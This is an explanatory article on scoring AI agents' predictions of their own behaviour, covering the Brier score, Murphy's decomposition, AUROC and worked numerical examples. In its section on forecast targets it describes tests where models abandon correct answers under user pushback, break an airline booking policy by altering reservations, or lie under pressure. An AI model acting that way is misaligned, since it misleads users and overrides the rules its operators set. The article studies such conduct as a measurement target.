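# How well AI agents predict their own actions: calibration measures and the decomposition of the Brier score

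## What a self-prediction is and how it is obtained

A self-prediction is a probability that an AI model states for an event that depends on its own later output or action. For example, a model may state the probability that it will solve a programming task, drop a correct answer because a user objects, or begin its next reply with the word "yes". People who hand work to an AI agent (a language model that acts in several steps, with tools such as a file editor or a booking system) would like to know beforehand what it will do. They cannot test it in every situation, but they can easily ask it. How much they should trust the answer depends on how well such predictions have matched what happened afterwards.

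The usual measure of agreement is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Statisticians can split it to separate the error caused by probabilities that are too high or too low from the error caused by failing to tell one case from another. Which error is larger matters because a record of past cases may be enough to correct the probabilities, but a forecaster that cannot tell the cases apart needs information it does not have.

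*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. One task was to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. An agent received the task description and could read the code and its history, but it could not change files or run anything. It estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was getting the exact name of a setting in the underlying Chromium engine right without outside documentation. A coding agent built on the same model wrote the patch (the set of edits to the code), which failed the hidden tests.

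That failure is consistent with the 45% forecast, because an event with a 45% probability fails to happen more often than not. It takes many such forecasts to tell whether the probabilities were accurate.

### The event, and who decides that it happened

When a model forecasts its success at a task, the recorded event is whether its work passes an external check, such as tests for code or an answer key for exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and had it write the programs in a separate run. The model therefore has to predict both what it will produce and whether that will be correct. A model may always predict correctly that it will choose option B and still misjudge its chances of success, because it wrongly takes B to be right.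 *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes this point about knowledge questions, where a bad forecast may come from ignorance of the subject rather than ignorance of oneself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that agents also face faulty tool results and changing environments, and a model can't determine how often these occur through introspection.

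When a model predicts its own action, the event is something the model does, regardless of whether the result is good. Blandfort and Pawar measured several such events. In their test of giving way to pushback, the model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on a different option, and the event is that the model abandons an answer that was correct. The answer key determines which cases count, but the change of answer is visible in the transcript. In their test of breaking a policy, the model plays an airline's booking agent. It has about 1,300 words of rules, tools that alter a live reservation database, and a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the rules forbid. The software does not prevent the model from complying. An episode is a violation if the model calls a tool that alters a booking, which a program detects from the log without human judgment. Transferring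 the customer to a human colleague does not count as a violation.

Lying under pressure is harder to record accurately. The experimenters first ask the model neutrally what it believes, then press it to assert otherwise, and a grader decides whether the assertion contradicts the belief. If the grader makes a mistake, the recorded outcome is wrong, and an accurate forecast can look inaccurate.

The narrowest target for a self-prediction is a property of the model's next output. Blandfort and Pawar describe earlier work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict properties of their own responses. A few lines of code can check a property such as whether the reply begins with a vowel, without reference to facts about the world. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that such properties should be easier to predict than conduct, because whatever determines the next reply is present in the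 computation that produces it, while a tendency to give in to users across hundreds of conversations is not present in any one computation. They offer this as an interpretation of their results and did not measure it.

The wording of the question also determines whether the forecast is about one case or a class of cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked both in how many of 100 similar situations the model would take the action and how likely it was to take it on one specific item, shown in full. The two forecasts are easy to confuse, but they can differ. A model that gives in during 20% of conversations may always give in on law questions and never on algebra questions. A 20% forecast would then be accurate for the class but wrong for each conversation in it.

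### Three ways to get the number

The simplest way to obtain a self-prediction is to ask the model for a probability, which it states as a number such as "72%" or "0.7". This works for any event that one can describe, including the outcome of a task with hundreds of steps, and a stated number is the only kind of forecast a user normally sees. The answer is sensitive to how the question is worded. Experimenters have asked for a probability between 0 and 1, a percentage, a number out of 10, a "confidence" instead of a probability, and a choice from a list of phrases. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares such prompts and reports low robustness for the stated numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of five.

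Another way reads the probability from inside the model. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. If the model has answered "Paris", the experimenter can look up how much probability it gave to "Paris". For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. A variant looks at the tokens of the confidence statement instead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), each digit from 0 to 9 stands for a tenth of the scale, and the forecast is the average of the ten midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave to each digit:

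$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

For long tasks, the probability of generating a particular answer is of little use for predicting whether it works. Thousands of different patches might pass the same tests, so the probability of writing one particular patch differs from the probability that it passes them.

The remaining way is to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. If it breaks the policy in 3 of 20 runs, the estimate is 15%. To estimate success, somebody has to mark each run, so people who lack an answer key often count how many runs arrived at the same answer instead. This is risky because a model can give the same wrong answer in all 20 runs. Counting the behaviour itself is hardly a self-prediction, since it measures what a self-prediction is about, and it is more useful as the standard for scoring one. In the setup from *Position*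 (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model states its probability of answering a question correctly before it answers, and the experimenter scores that number against the share of correct answers over repeated samples of the same question.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have good token probabilities and bad stated ones, or the reverse. Across five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang kept every answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. That probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a confidence. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set by the first measure, and overconfident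 in all 20 by the second. The change in text also altered how the answers ranked by probability, so the two measures differed by more than scale.

Most of these models were small, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones. A claim that a model "is overconfident" therefore needs to specify the signal and the prompt, and token probabilities on trivia questions are weak evidence about the percentage a coding agent writes down before it starts work.

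### Which agent the forecast is about

The agent in these experiments is a model together with a prompt, a set of tools and sampling settings (chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). Changing any of these may change the agent's behaviour, and the forecast may then be about a different agent from the one that was run.

Kaddour and colleagues explicitly ask for the probability that an agent built on the same underlying model as the forecaster will succeed, given whatever information the forecaster has. The forecasting agent can have a different prompt from the agent that does the work, and before the work starts it can only read, while the other agent can edit and run code. This is close to how a person might use such a forecast, but the forecaster is predicting a closely related agent rather than itself.

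Reasoning is the hardest setting to handle. Many recent models write a long hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. On a short programming problem, such a model could work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning and only then state its probability of success, which would no longer be a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks. Their results for those models hold only with reasoning off, though many people use the models with it on. Blandfort and Pawar treat each reasoning setting as a separate identity and never score predictions made under one setting against behaviour under another.

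They do accept a mismatch in temperature. Their models answer the forecasting question at temperature 0, where chance plays almost no part, while the behaviour comes from repeated runs under other settings (0.7 for the airline agent). They argue that this can shift the general level of the forecasts but has little effect on their main measure, which is how well the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates. The level does matter for checking whether actions forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time, and there the mismatch could be mistaken for an error of self-knowledge.

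### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 30. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted event happened, is 30%.

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster says "30%" before each of 100 tasks, and 30 of them succeed. Its calibration is perfect, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks to hand over, because it gives the same probability to tasks that will succeed and tasks that will fail.

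Another forecaster says "90%" before each of the 30 tasks that the agent goes on to solve and "80%" before each of the 70 that it fails. The ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event happens is called discrimination. This forecaster's discrimination is perfect, because every success got a higher forecast than every failure. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random success got a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5 and this one scores 1, but its forecasts are much too high, averaging 83% when the agent solves 30% of the tasks. An employer who accepts every task with a forecast above 50% will accept all 100 and pay for 70 failures.

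An employer who keeps records will soon learn that one agent's "90%" means yes and its "80%" means no, but records can't provide comparable information about an agent that always says "30%". As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, adding the same amount to every forecast does not change AUROC, so a study that reports only AUROC cannot detect inflated forecasts.

Barkan and colleagues define overconfidence as the average forecast minus the actual success rate, which makes it a narrower concept than miscalibration. A forecaster who says "90%" and "10%" equally often, on tasks that all have a 50% chance of success, would show no overconfidence by this measure because the errors cancel, even though every forecast is off by 40 percentage points.

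### From the weather to oneself

Meteorologists ran into these problems first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), writing at the United States Weather Bureau, described more than half a century of controversy over how to grade forecasts. He worried that forecasters tailor their forecasts to the grading rule. If the rule rewards something other than an honest opinion, working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. He proposed the squared-error score that now carries his name because, under it, a forecaster does best by stating what he believes, and one with no skill does best by stating the long-run frequency of rain.

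Brier also compared stated probabilities with outcomes in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they gave it 40% to 59%, it rained 29% of the time, and below 20% it rained 7% of the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecasters gave it a higher probability, but most of their probabilities were too high. Brier advised forecasters to adjust their scale.

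Forecasts about oneself differ from weather forecasts in two ways. First, an experimenter can give an agent the same task repeatedly from the same starting state, and so estimate its propensity, the true probability that this agent does this thing in this situation. Blandfort and Pawar ran each airline task eight times, which is enough for a rough estimate. A given day's weather happens only once, so nobody can check whether the chance of rain was really 40%. The second difference is a drawback, because an agent that puts its chance of refusing at 90% may have some control over whether it refuses, whereas a weather forecaster cannot control the rain.

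## The Brier score and its three parts

For a set of $N$ predictions, let $p_i$ be the probability that the forecaster stated in case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A forecaster that says 100% before every success and 0% before every failure scores 0, and one that does the opposite scores 1. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25 whatever happens. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his original score runs from 0 to 2. Readers have to halve scores from papers that use his version before comparing them with scores from most newer papers.

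### Why honest reports do best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. It expects a squared error of $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and of $p^2$ with probability $1-q$, so its expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

In *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark where AI agents forecast prediction-market questions, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give a short proof that forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting their true belief. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$, the expected loss is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The report doesn't affect $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when the report equals the belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of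 1.

Some other plausible scores lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. The error rate counts a forecast as wrong if it falls on the wrong side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

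A language model asked to estimate its chances may have no information about the score, in which case the score gives it no incentive to be honest or dishonest. Strict propriety still matters for measurement, because any forecast other than the true probability scores worse on average. The proof assumes that $q$ does not depend on what the forecaster reports.

The guarantee also covers only the score itself, and it can fail when a prize depends on the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football prediction tournament in his mathematics department. He was leading with a few games to go, so he protected his lead by replacing his calculated probabilities with more cautious ones, close to the bookmakers'. A forecaster in second or third place does better to gamble on extreme forecasts. MacKay therefore advises against winner-takes-all prizes and bonuses for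 passing a threshold.

### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a forecaster uses only $K$ different values, for example multiples of 10%. It states the value $P_k$ in $n_k$ cases, and the event happens in a fraction $f_k$ of those cases. Within this group, a fraction $f_k$ of the cases have a squared error of $(1-P_k)^2$ and the others have a squared error of $P_k^2$. The average is

$$f_k(1-P_k)^2+(1-f_k)P_k^2=(P_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$$

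which is the algebra from the proof of propriety, with the observed frequency $f_k$ in place of the belief $q$. Averaging over all the groups, each weighted by its share of the cases, gives

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{REL}}+\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}f_k(1-f_k)$$

REL is miscalibration, the average squared gap between the forecast probability in each group and how often the event happened in that group. Most papers call it "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value means less reliable forecasts. The other sum is the variance of outcomes within the groups, which is zero only if every group is all successes or all failures. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits this two-part version to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders.

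The variance inside the groups mixes the forecaster's ability to sort the cases with the difficulty of the cases themselves. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two by bringing in the base rate $\bar y$. The base rate is the weighted average of the group frequencies, so the spread of those frequencies around it is

$$\text{RES}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}f_k^2-\bar y^2$$

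The variance inside the groups is then

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}f_k(1-f_k)=\bar y-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}f_k^2=\bar y(1-\bar y)-\text{RES}$$

The quantity $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the variance of all the outcomes taken together, or UNC. Substituting this into the two-part version gives Murphy's decomposition:

$$B=\text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC}$$

RES, the resolution, has a minus sign because sorting the cases into groups with different success rates lowers the Brier score. RES cannot exceed UNC, and the two are equal when each group contains only successes or only failures.

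Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the three parts can also be computed from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts corrected by replacing every $P_k$ with the observed frequency $f_k$, and a constant forecast of the base rate. REL is the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the corrected ones. RES is the score of the constant forecast minus the score of the corrected ones, and UNC is the score of the constant forecast. REL therefore measures how much a perfect correction of the stated probabilities would lower the Brier score. In practice the correction has to be estimated from past cases, and it usually lowers the score on new cases by less. The decomposition is exact for forecasts with a limited number of values, but if the experimenter has to sort continuous forecasts into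 bins, the parts may not add up to the score.

### A worked example

An agent says 0.9 before 100 tasks and solves 50 of them. It says 0.6 before another 100 tasks and solves 20. It has solved 70 of 200 tasks, so the base rate is 0.35, and the parts are

$$\text{UNC}=0.35\times0.65=0.2275$$

$$\text{REL}=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)^2+\tfrac12(0.6-0.2)^2=0.16$$

$$\text{RES}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.35)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-0.35)^2=0.0225$$

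$$B=0.16-0.0225+0.2275=0.365$$

Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. Among the tasks with a forecast of 0.9, the 50 successes each have a squared error of 0.01 and the 50 failures each have 0.81, for a total of 41. Among the tasks with a forecast of 0.6, the 20 successes each have 0.16 and the 80 failures each have 0.36, for a total of 32. The sum is 73, which divided by 200 tasks is 0.365.

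Suppose a second agent forecasts the same 200 results and says 0.35 every time. It scores 0.2275, far better than the first agent's 0.365, although its forecasts don't distinguish between tasks. But if an employer reads the first agent's "0.9" as 0.5 and its "0.6" as 0.2, the corrected forecasts score 0.205 and beat the constant forecast. The Brier score alone is therefore not a reliable guide to which agent has more useful information, because the ranking depends on whether anybody has corrected the forecasts.

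Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that both observations hold generally. No forecast that uses only the stated numbers can have a better expected score than the perfectly corrected one. And when forecasters are miscalibrated, we can't predict how the score will rank them, even if one has all of another's information and more.

The remaining 0.205 is the variance inside the two groups. Half the tasks with a forecast of 0.9 succeeded, and the forecast did not distinguish them from the half that failed. Some of that variance may be chance in how the agent's runs turn out, and some may be grouping loss, which arises when one forecast value covers tasks with different propensities.

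### Comparing forecasters

Whether a Brier score of 0.13 is good depends on the base rate. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate the probability of a disease in different groups of patients. Doctor A scores 0.13 and Doctor B scores 0.23. But only 10% of A's patients have the disease, so A would have done better by saying "10%" every time, which scores 0.09. Since 45% of B's patients have the disease, saying "45%" every time would have scored 0.2475, which is worse than B's actual score.

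The same problem arises with AI agents. If an agent solves 5% of the tasks in a hard benchmark, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, but if it solves half the tasks in an easier one, no constant forecast scores better than 0.25. A low Brier score on the hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

The usual adjustment is the Brier skill score, which is the proportional improvement on a reference forecast:

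$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

When the reference is the base rate, $B_{\text{ref}}$ equals UNC and the skill score becomes

$$\text{BSS}=\frac{\text{RES}-\text{REL}}{\text{UNC}}$$

The skill score is positive when resolution exceeds miscalibration. In the worked example, the agent's score is −0.60 before correction and 0.10 after.

The adjustment has drawbacks. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different observed frequencies. Dividing by UNC also makes the same value of REL lower the skill score about five times as much at a base rate of 5% as at 50%. The skill score is also technically improper when its denominator is calculated from the outcomes being forecast, though this matters little in large samples. Yates adds that forecasting the base rate can itself take skill, since a banker would have a much better idea of the typical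 loan default rate than a layperson.

The base rate may also be too weak a reference. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures with a score that extends the Brier score to continuous quantities. When he changed the reference from the long-term distribution of temperatures to a forecast based on the previous summer, the measured resolution of the same forecasts fell from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. Much of their apparent skill came from a trend that anybody could have extrapolated. For a coding agent, a comparably demanding reference might be its past success rate on each type of task.

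When two forecasters predict the same events, UNC is the same for both and disappears from the difference between their scores. A self-prediction and an outside forecast of the same agent can therefore be compared part by part:

$$B_{\text{self}}-B_{\text{out}}=(\text{REL}_{\text{self}}-\text{REL}_{\text{out}})+(\text{RES}_{\text{out}}-\text{RES}_{\text{self}})$$

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this identity to compare AI agents with market prices. An agent can beat the market by better separating likely events from unlikely ones, by giving better calibrated probabilities, or both.

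Suppose an outside forecaster also predicts the 200 tasks in the worked example. It gives the agent a 0.5 probability of success before each of 100 tasks, of which the agent solves 60, and 0.2 before each of the other 100, of which the agent solves 10. The outside forecaster has a REL of 0.01, a RES of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.175. Its Brier score is 0.19 lower than the self-prediction's, with 0.15 of the difference due to better calibration and 0.04 to better resolution. Correcting the self-prediction's calibration would remove most of the gap, but the outside forecaster would still score better because it is better at telling which tasks the agent will solve.

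The comparison requires both forecasters to cover the same cases. If a model gives no forecast for the hardest tasks, the experimenter has to drop those tasks for the outside forecaster too.

Splitting the score can also show how a forecaster improved. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a 2026 preprint, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. One group practised with a display of cautious probabilities from an AI system. That group's REL fell by about 0.020, to 0.041. Its RES rose by only 0.010, not credibly more than in the groups that saw other displays. The group's estimates had become less extreme, but there was little sign that the display had made people better at telling the cells apart.

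### Why AUROC differs from resolution

AUROC compares every success with every failure. The worked example has 70 successes and 130 failures, which makes 9,100 pairs. In 4,000 of them, the success had a forecast of 0.9 and the failure had a forecast of 0.6. In another 4,100, the two forecasts were equal, so each of these pairs counts as half. AUROC is therefore (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or 0.665.

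AUROC depends on the order of the forecasts, not their values. A strictly increasing recalibration map keeps forecasts in the same order and never merges two different ones, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the proof and notes that a map that merges different values can change AUROC by creating ties. Correcting 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the Brier score from 0.365 to 0.205 and leaves AUROC at 0.665.

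*Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) gives the example of halving every forecast, which leaves AUROC unchanged and usually makes the Brier score worse. The overconfident agent in the worked example is an exception. Halving changes its forecasts to 0.45 and 0.3 and lowers its Brier score to 0.211.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a more extreme case, a forecaster that always gives probabilities slightly above 0.5 for successes and slightly below 0.5 for failures. On the same 200 tasks, a forecaster that gives 0.51 before every success and 0.49 before every failure has an AUROC of 1 but a worse Brier score than the forecaster that always gives 0.35.

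| Forecasts for the same 200 tasks | REL | RES | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.365 | −0.60 | 0.665 |
| Agent's own, corrected: 0.5 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.205 | 0.10 | 0.665 |
| Always 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outside forecaster: 0.5 or 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 0.23 | 0.775 |
| 0.51 before successes, 0.49 before failures | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.240 | −0.06 | 1 |

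Resolution, like AUROC, is unaffected by the level of the forecasts. Unlike AUROC, it depends only on how the forecasts group the cases, and the order of the groups is irrelevant. Yates gives the example of a market analyst who says "20%" before stock prices that always rise and "70%" before prices that never do. This analyst has perfect resolution and an AUROC of 0. Yates argues that a smart investor should prefer this analyst to a perfectly calibrated one, whose "20%" and "70%" forecasts are followed by rises 20% and 70% of the time. However, an investor who follows the first analyst's forecasts will lose money until they learn to read the numbers in reverse.

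Resolution is also in the same units as the Brier score and can't exceed UNC. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of conversations, UNC is 0.0196, so even perfect discrimination can't lower the Brier score by more than that. AUROC has the same range at every base rate. It can be close to 1 for a rare behaviour even if most of the agent's high forecasts are false alarms, because the false alarms may still be a small share of the many cases in which the behaviour didn't occur.

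Two calibrated forecasters can have the same resolution but be useful to different people. Suppose an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks. Forecaster X gives 100 tasks a 0.75 chance of success, and the agent solves 75 of them. X gives the other 100 a 0.25 chance, and the agent solves 25. Forecaster Y gives 40 tasks a chance of 1, and the agent solves them all. Y gives the other 160 a 0.375 chance, and the agent solves 60. Both forecasters have a resolution of 0.0625, but X's AUROC is 0.75 and Y's is 0.70. An employer who gains as much from a success as he loses from a failure does better with X, because he accepts 100 tasks and gains a net 50, compared with 40 tasks and a net 40 under Y. If he loses nine times as much from a failure as he earns from a success, X's forecasts never justify accepting a task, but he can still safely accept the 40 tasks that Y rates at 1. *Miscalibrated AI Improves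 Human Calibration* makes the general point that resolution is an incomplete summary for this reason.

### Separating the average error from the rest

Murphy's REL combines forecasts that are too high on average with forecasts that are too extreme. Yates separates these with a decomposition that needs no grouping and works for continuous forecasts. It uses the mean forecast $\bar p$, the variance of the forecasts, and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes (how far they rise and fall together):

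$$B=\bar y(1-\bar y)+\text{Var}(p)+(\bar p-\bar y)^2-2\,\text{Cov}(p,y)$$

The mean forecast in the worked example is 0.75, so the squared average error is (0.75 − 0.35)², or 0.16. The variance of the forecasts and the covariance are both 0.0225. The sum is 0.2275 + 0.0225 + 0.16 − 0.045 = 0.365, as before. The squared average error equals REL, so all of this agent's miscalibration comes from its general optimism. Subtracting 0.4 from every forecast would remove it.

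By contrast, if the observed frequencies match the chances, the forecaster that says 90% and 10% equally often about tasks with a 50% chance of success has the same REL of 0.16 but an average error of zero. All of its miscalibration comes from variation in its forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. Subtracting a constant from every forecast would increase the miscalibration, and the forecaster would do better to say 50% every time.

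The covariance equals UNC multiplied by the difference between the average forecast before successes and the average forecast before failures. Yates regarded it as the heart of forecasting skill. He tested the method on 38 students and academics who predicted 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 13 of the games, so UNC was again 0.2275. Only nine people scored better than that, and 15 scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. On average, participants' forecasts of a home win were only 7 percentage points higher when the home team won than when it lost. Their forecasts varied ten to eleven times as much as this difference required.

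Yates complained that psychologists had concentrated on calibration and neglected the ability to tell cases apart. He cited Sanders's review of years of weather forecasts, in which miscalibration typically accounted for a much smaller share of the Brier score than the variance within groups. Sanders concluded that removing miscalibration entirely would not have advanced forecasting much. In the worked example, by contrast, correcting the agent's miscalibration would remove 44% of its Brier score.

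### The logarithmic score

Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, splits into Murphy's three parts, uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Each such score has its own entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability is, and its own divergence, which measures how far a forecast lies from the true probability. Uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate. Miscalibration is the average divergence of the stated forecasts from the observed frequencies, and resolution is the average divergence of the base rate from those frequencies. For the Brier score, the entropy of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ and the divergence is the squared difference, which gives Murphy's formula.

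The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the forecasts in the worked example have an uncertainty of 0.647, a resolution of 0.051 and a miscalibration of 0.423, for a total score of about 1.02. Under the Brier score, the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 contribute equally to the miscalibration, since both are 0.4 too high. Under the logarithmic score, the forecasts of 0.9 account for 60% of the miscalibration, because this score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

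MacKay gives the general rule that, for a small error of fixed size, the Brier penalty is the same whatever the true probability $q$ is, while the logarithmic penalty is proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$. The logarithmic penalty for the same error is therefore about 25 times as large at a true probability of 1% as at 50%. This sensitivity can be an advantage for rare but serious actions, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters but barely affects the Brier score.

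However, one forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong makes the average logarithmic score infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score. Forecasts from language models are often round numbers, including 100%, so an experimenter who uses the logarithmic score usually has to choose a limit for extreme forecasts, such as 99%, and the results depend partly on that choice.

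### Bias, information and noise

A stated probability may also vary for reasons unrelated to the event. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, treat this noise as a separate source of error. They imagine that all the relevant evidence adds up to a hidden quantity $Z^*$ with a variance of 1, and that the event happens if $Z^*$ is positive. The forecaster works from its own reading of the evidence, $Z_0$. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and the three sources of error are

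$$\text{bias}=E[Z_0]-E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information}=\text{Cov}(Z_0,Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise}=\text{Var}(Z_0)-\text{Cov}(Z_0,Z^*)$$

In one of their examples, somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another sees the same toss and an unrelated one, and wrongly believes that both count. She says 1 if both show heads and 0 otherwise. Both forecasters' predictions average 0.25, the base rate, and have the same covariance with the outcome.

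In Murphy's decomposition, UNC is 0.1875 for both forecasters. The forecaster who sees only the relevant toss has a REL of 0, a RES of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.125. For the other forecaster, the noise raises REL to 0.083, lowers RES to 0.021 and doubles the Brier score to 0.25. A large REL therefore need not mean that a forecaster is systematically optimistic or pessimistic.

The model requires stronger assumptions than Murphy's algebra, chiefly that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about the noise and allowed for it, no amount of data could distinguish their forecasts from those of people with less information. The effects of bias, information and noise also depend on each other, so the share of an improvement that each one explains varies with the order in which the analyst changes them. Satopää and colleagues average the shares over all six orders.

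They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with thousands of participants. Teamwork, training in probabilistic reasoning, and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. Noise reduction contributed most in each case, even though the training was meant to remove biases. They later found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simply averaging forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. If a model gives different probabilities when asked the same question several times, averaging its answers may therefore reduce its miscalibration without any record of past outcomes, but it would not help an agent that is 40 points too optimistic every time.

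## When miscalibration counts as the dominant error

The claim that miscalibration is an agent's main error can mean any of three things, and the same forecasts can support one and refute another.

On the *majority reading*, miscalibration is the dominant error when it makes up more than half of the Brier score. The rest of the score, UNC − RES, is the variance of outcomes within groups of equal forecasts, so this means REL > UNC − RES.

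On the *baseline reading*, miscalibration is the dominant error when it adds more to the Brier score than the agent's discrimination subtracts (REL > RES). This happens exactly when the Brier score is above UNC, meaning the agent's forecasts score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

The *self-knowledge reading* compares the agent with a perfect self-predictor, which knows its own propensity in every situation. A perfect self-predictor has no miscalibration and never gives the same forecast to situations with different propensities. On this reading, calling miscalibration dominant means that it adds more to the agent's Brier score than giving such situations the same forecast does (REL > grouping loss).

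In the worked example, where the agent forecasts 0.9 or 0.6, REL is 0.16, RES is 0.0225 and UNC is 0.2275. The claim that miscalibration dominates fails on the majority reading, because REL is less than UNC − RES, which is 0.205. It holds easily on the baseline reading. Forecasts and outcomes alone cannot settle the self-knowledge reading. If all the tasks within each group had the same propensity, the 0.205 would all be chance, the grouping loss would be zero, and the claim would hold. If every task were certain to succeed or certain to fail, the 0.205 would all be grouping loss, which exceeds REL, and the claim would fail.

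### Separating grouping loss from chance

Let $\pi_i$ be the agent's propensity in case $i$. The expected squared error of a forecast $p_i$ is

$$(p_i-\pi_i)^2+\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$$

by the same algebra that shows why honest reports do best. Even a forecast that equals the propensity leaves the second term, because a task with a propensity of 0.8 still fails one time in five.

Now consider all the cases with the forecast $P_k$, and let $m_k$ be their average propensity. Write the error $P_k-\pi_i$ as $(P_k-m_k)+(m_k-\pi_i)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because deviations from an average cancel, so the mean of $(P_k-\pi_i)^2$ in the group is $(P_k-m_k)^2$ plus the variance of the propensities. Averaging over the groups gives

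$$E[B]=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-m_k)^2}_{\text{REL}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\text{Var}_k(\pi)}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)}_{\text{irreducible part}}$$

The formula gives the expected score, so it uses the average propensity $m_k$ where Murphy's version uses the observed frequency $f_k$. The two quantities are close in large groups.

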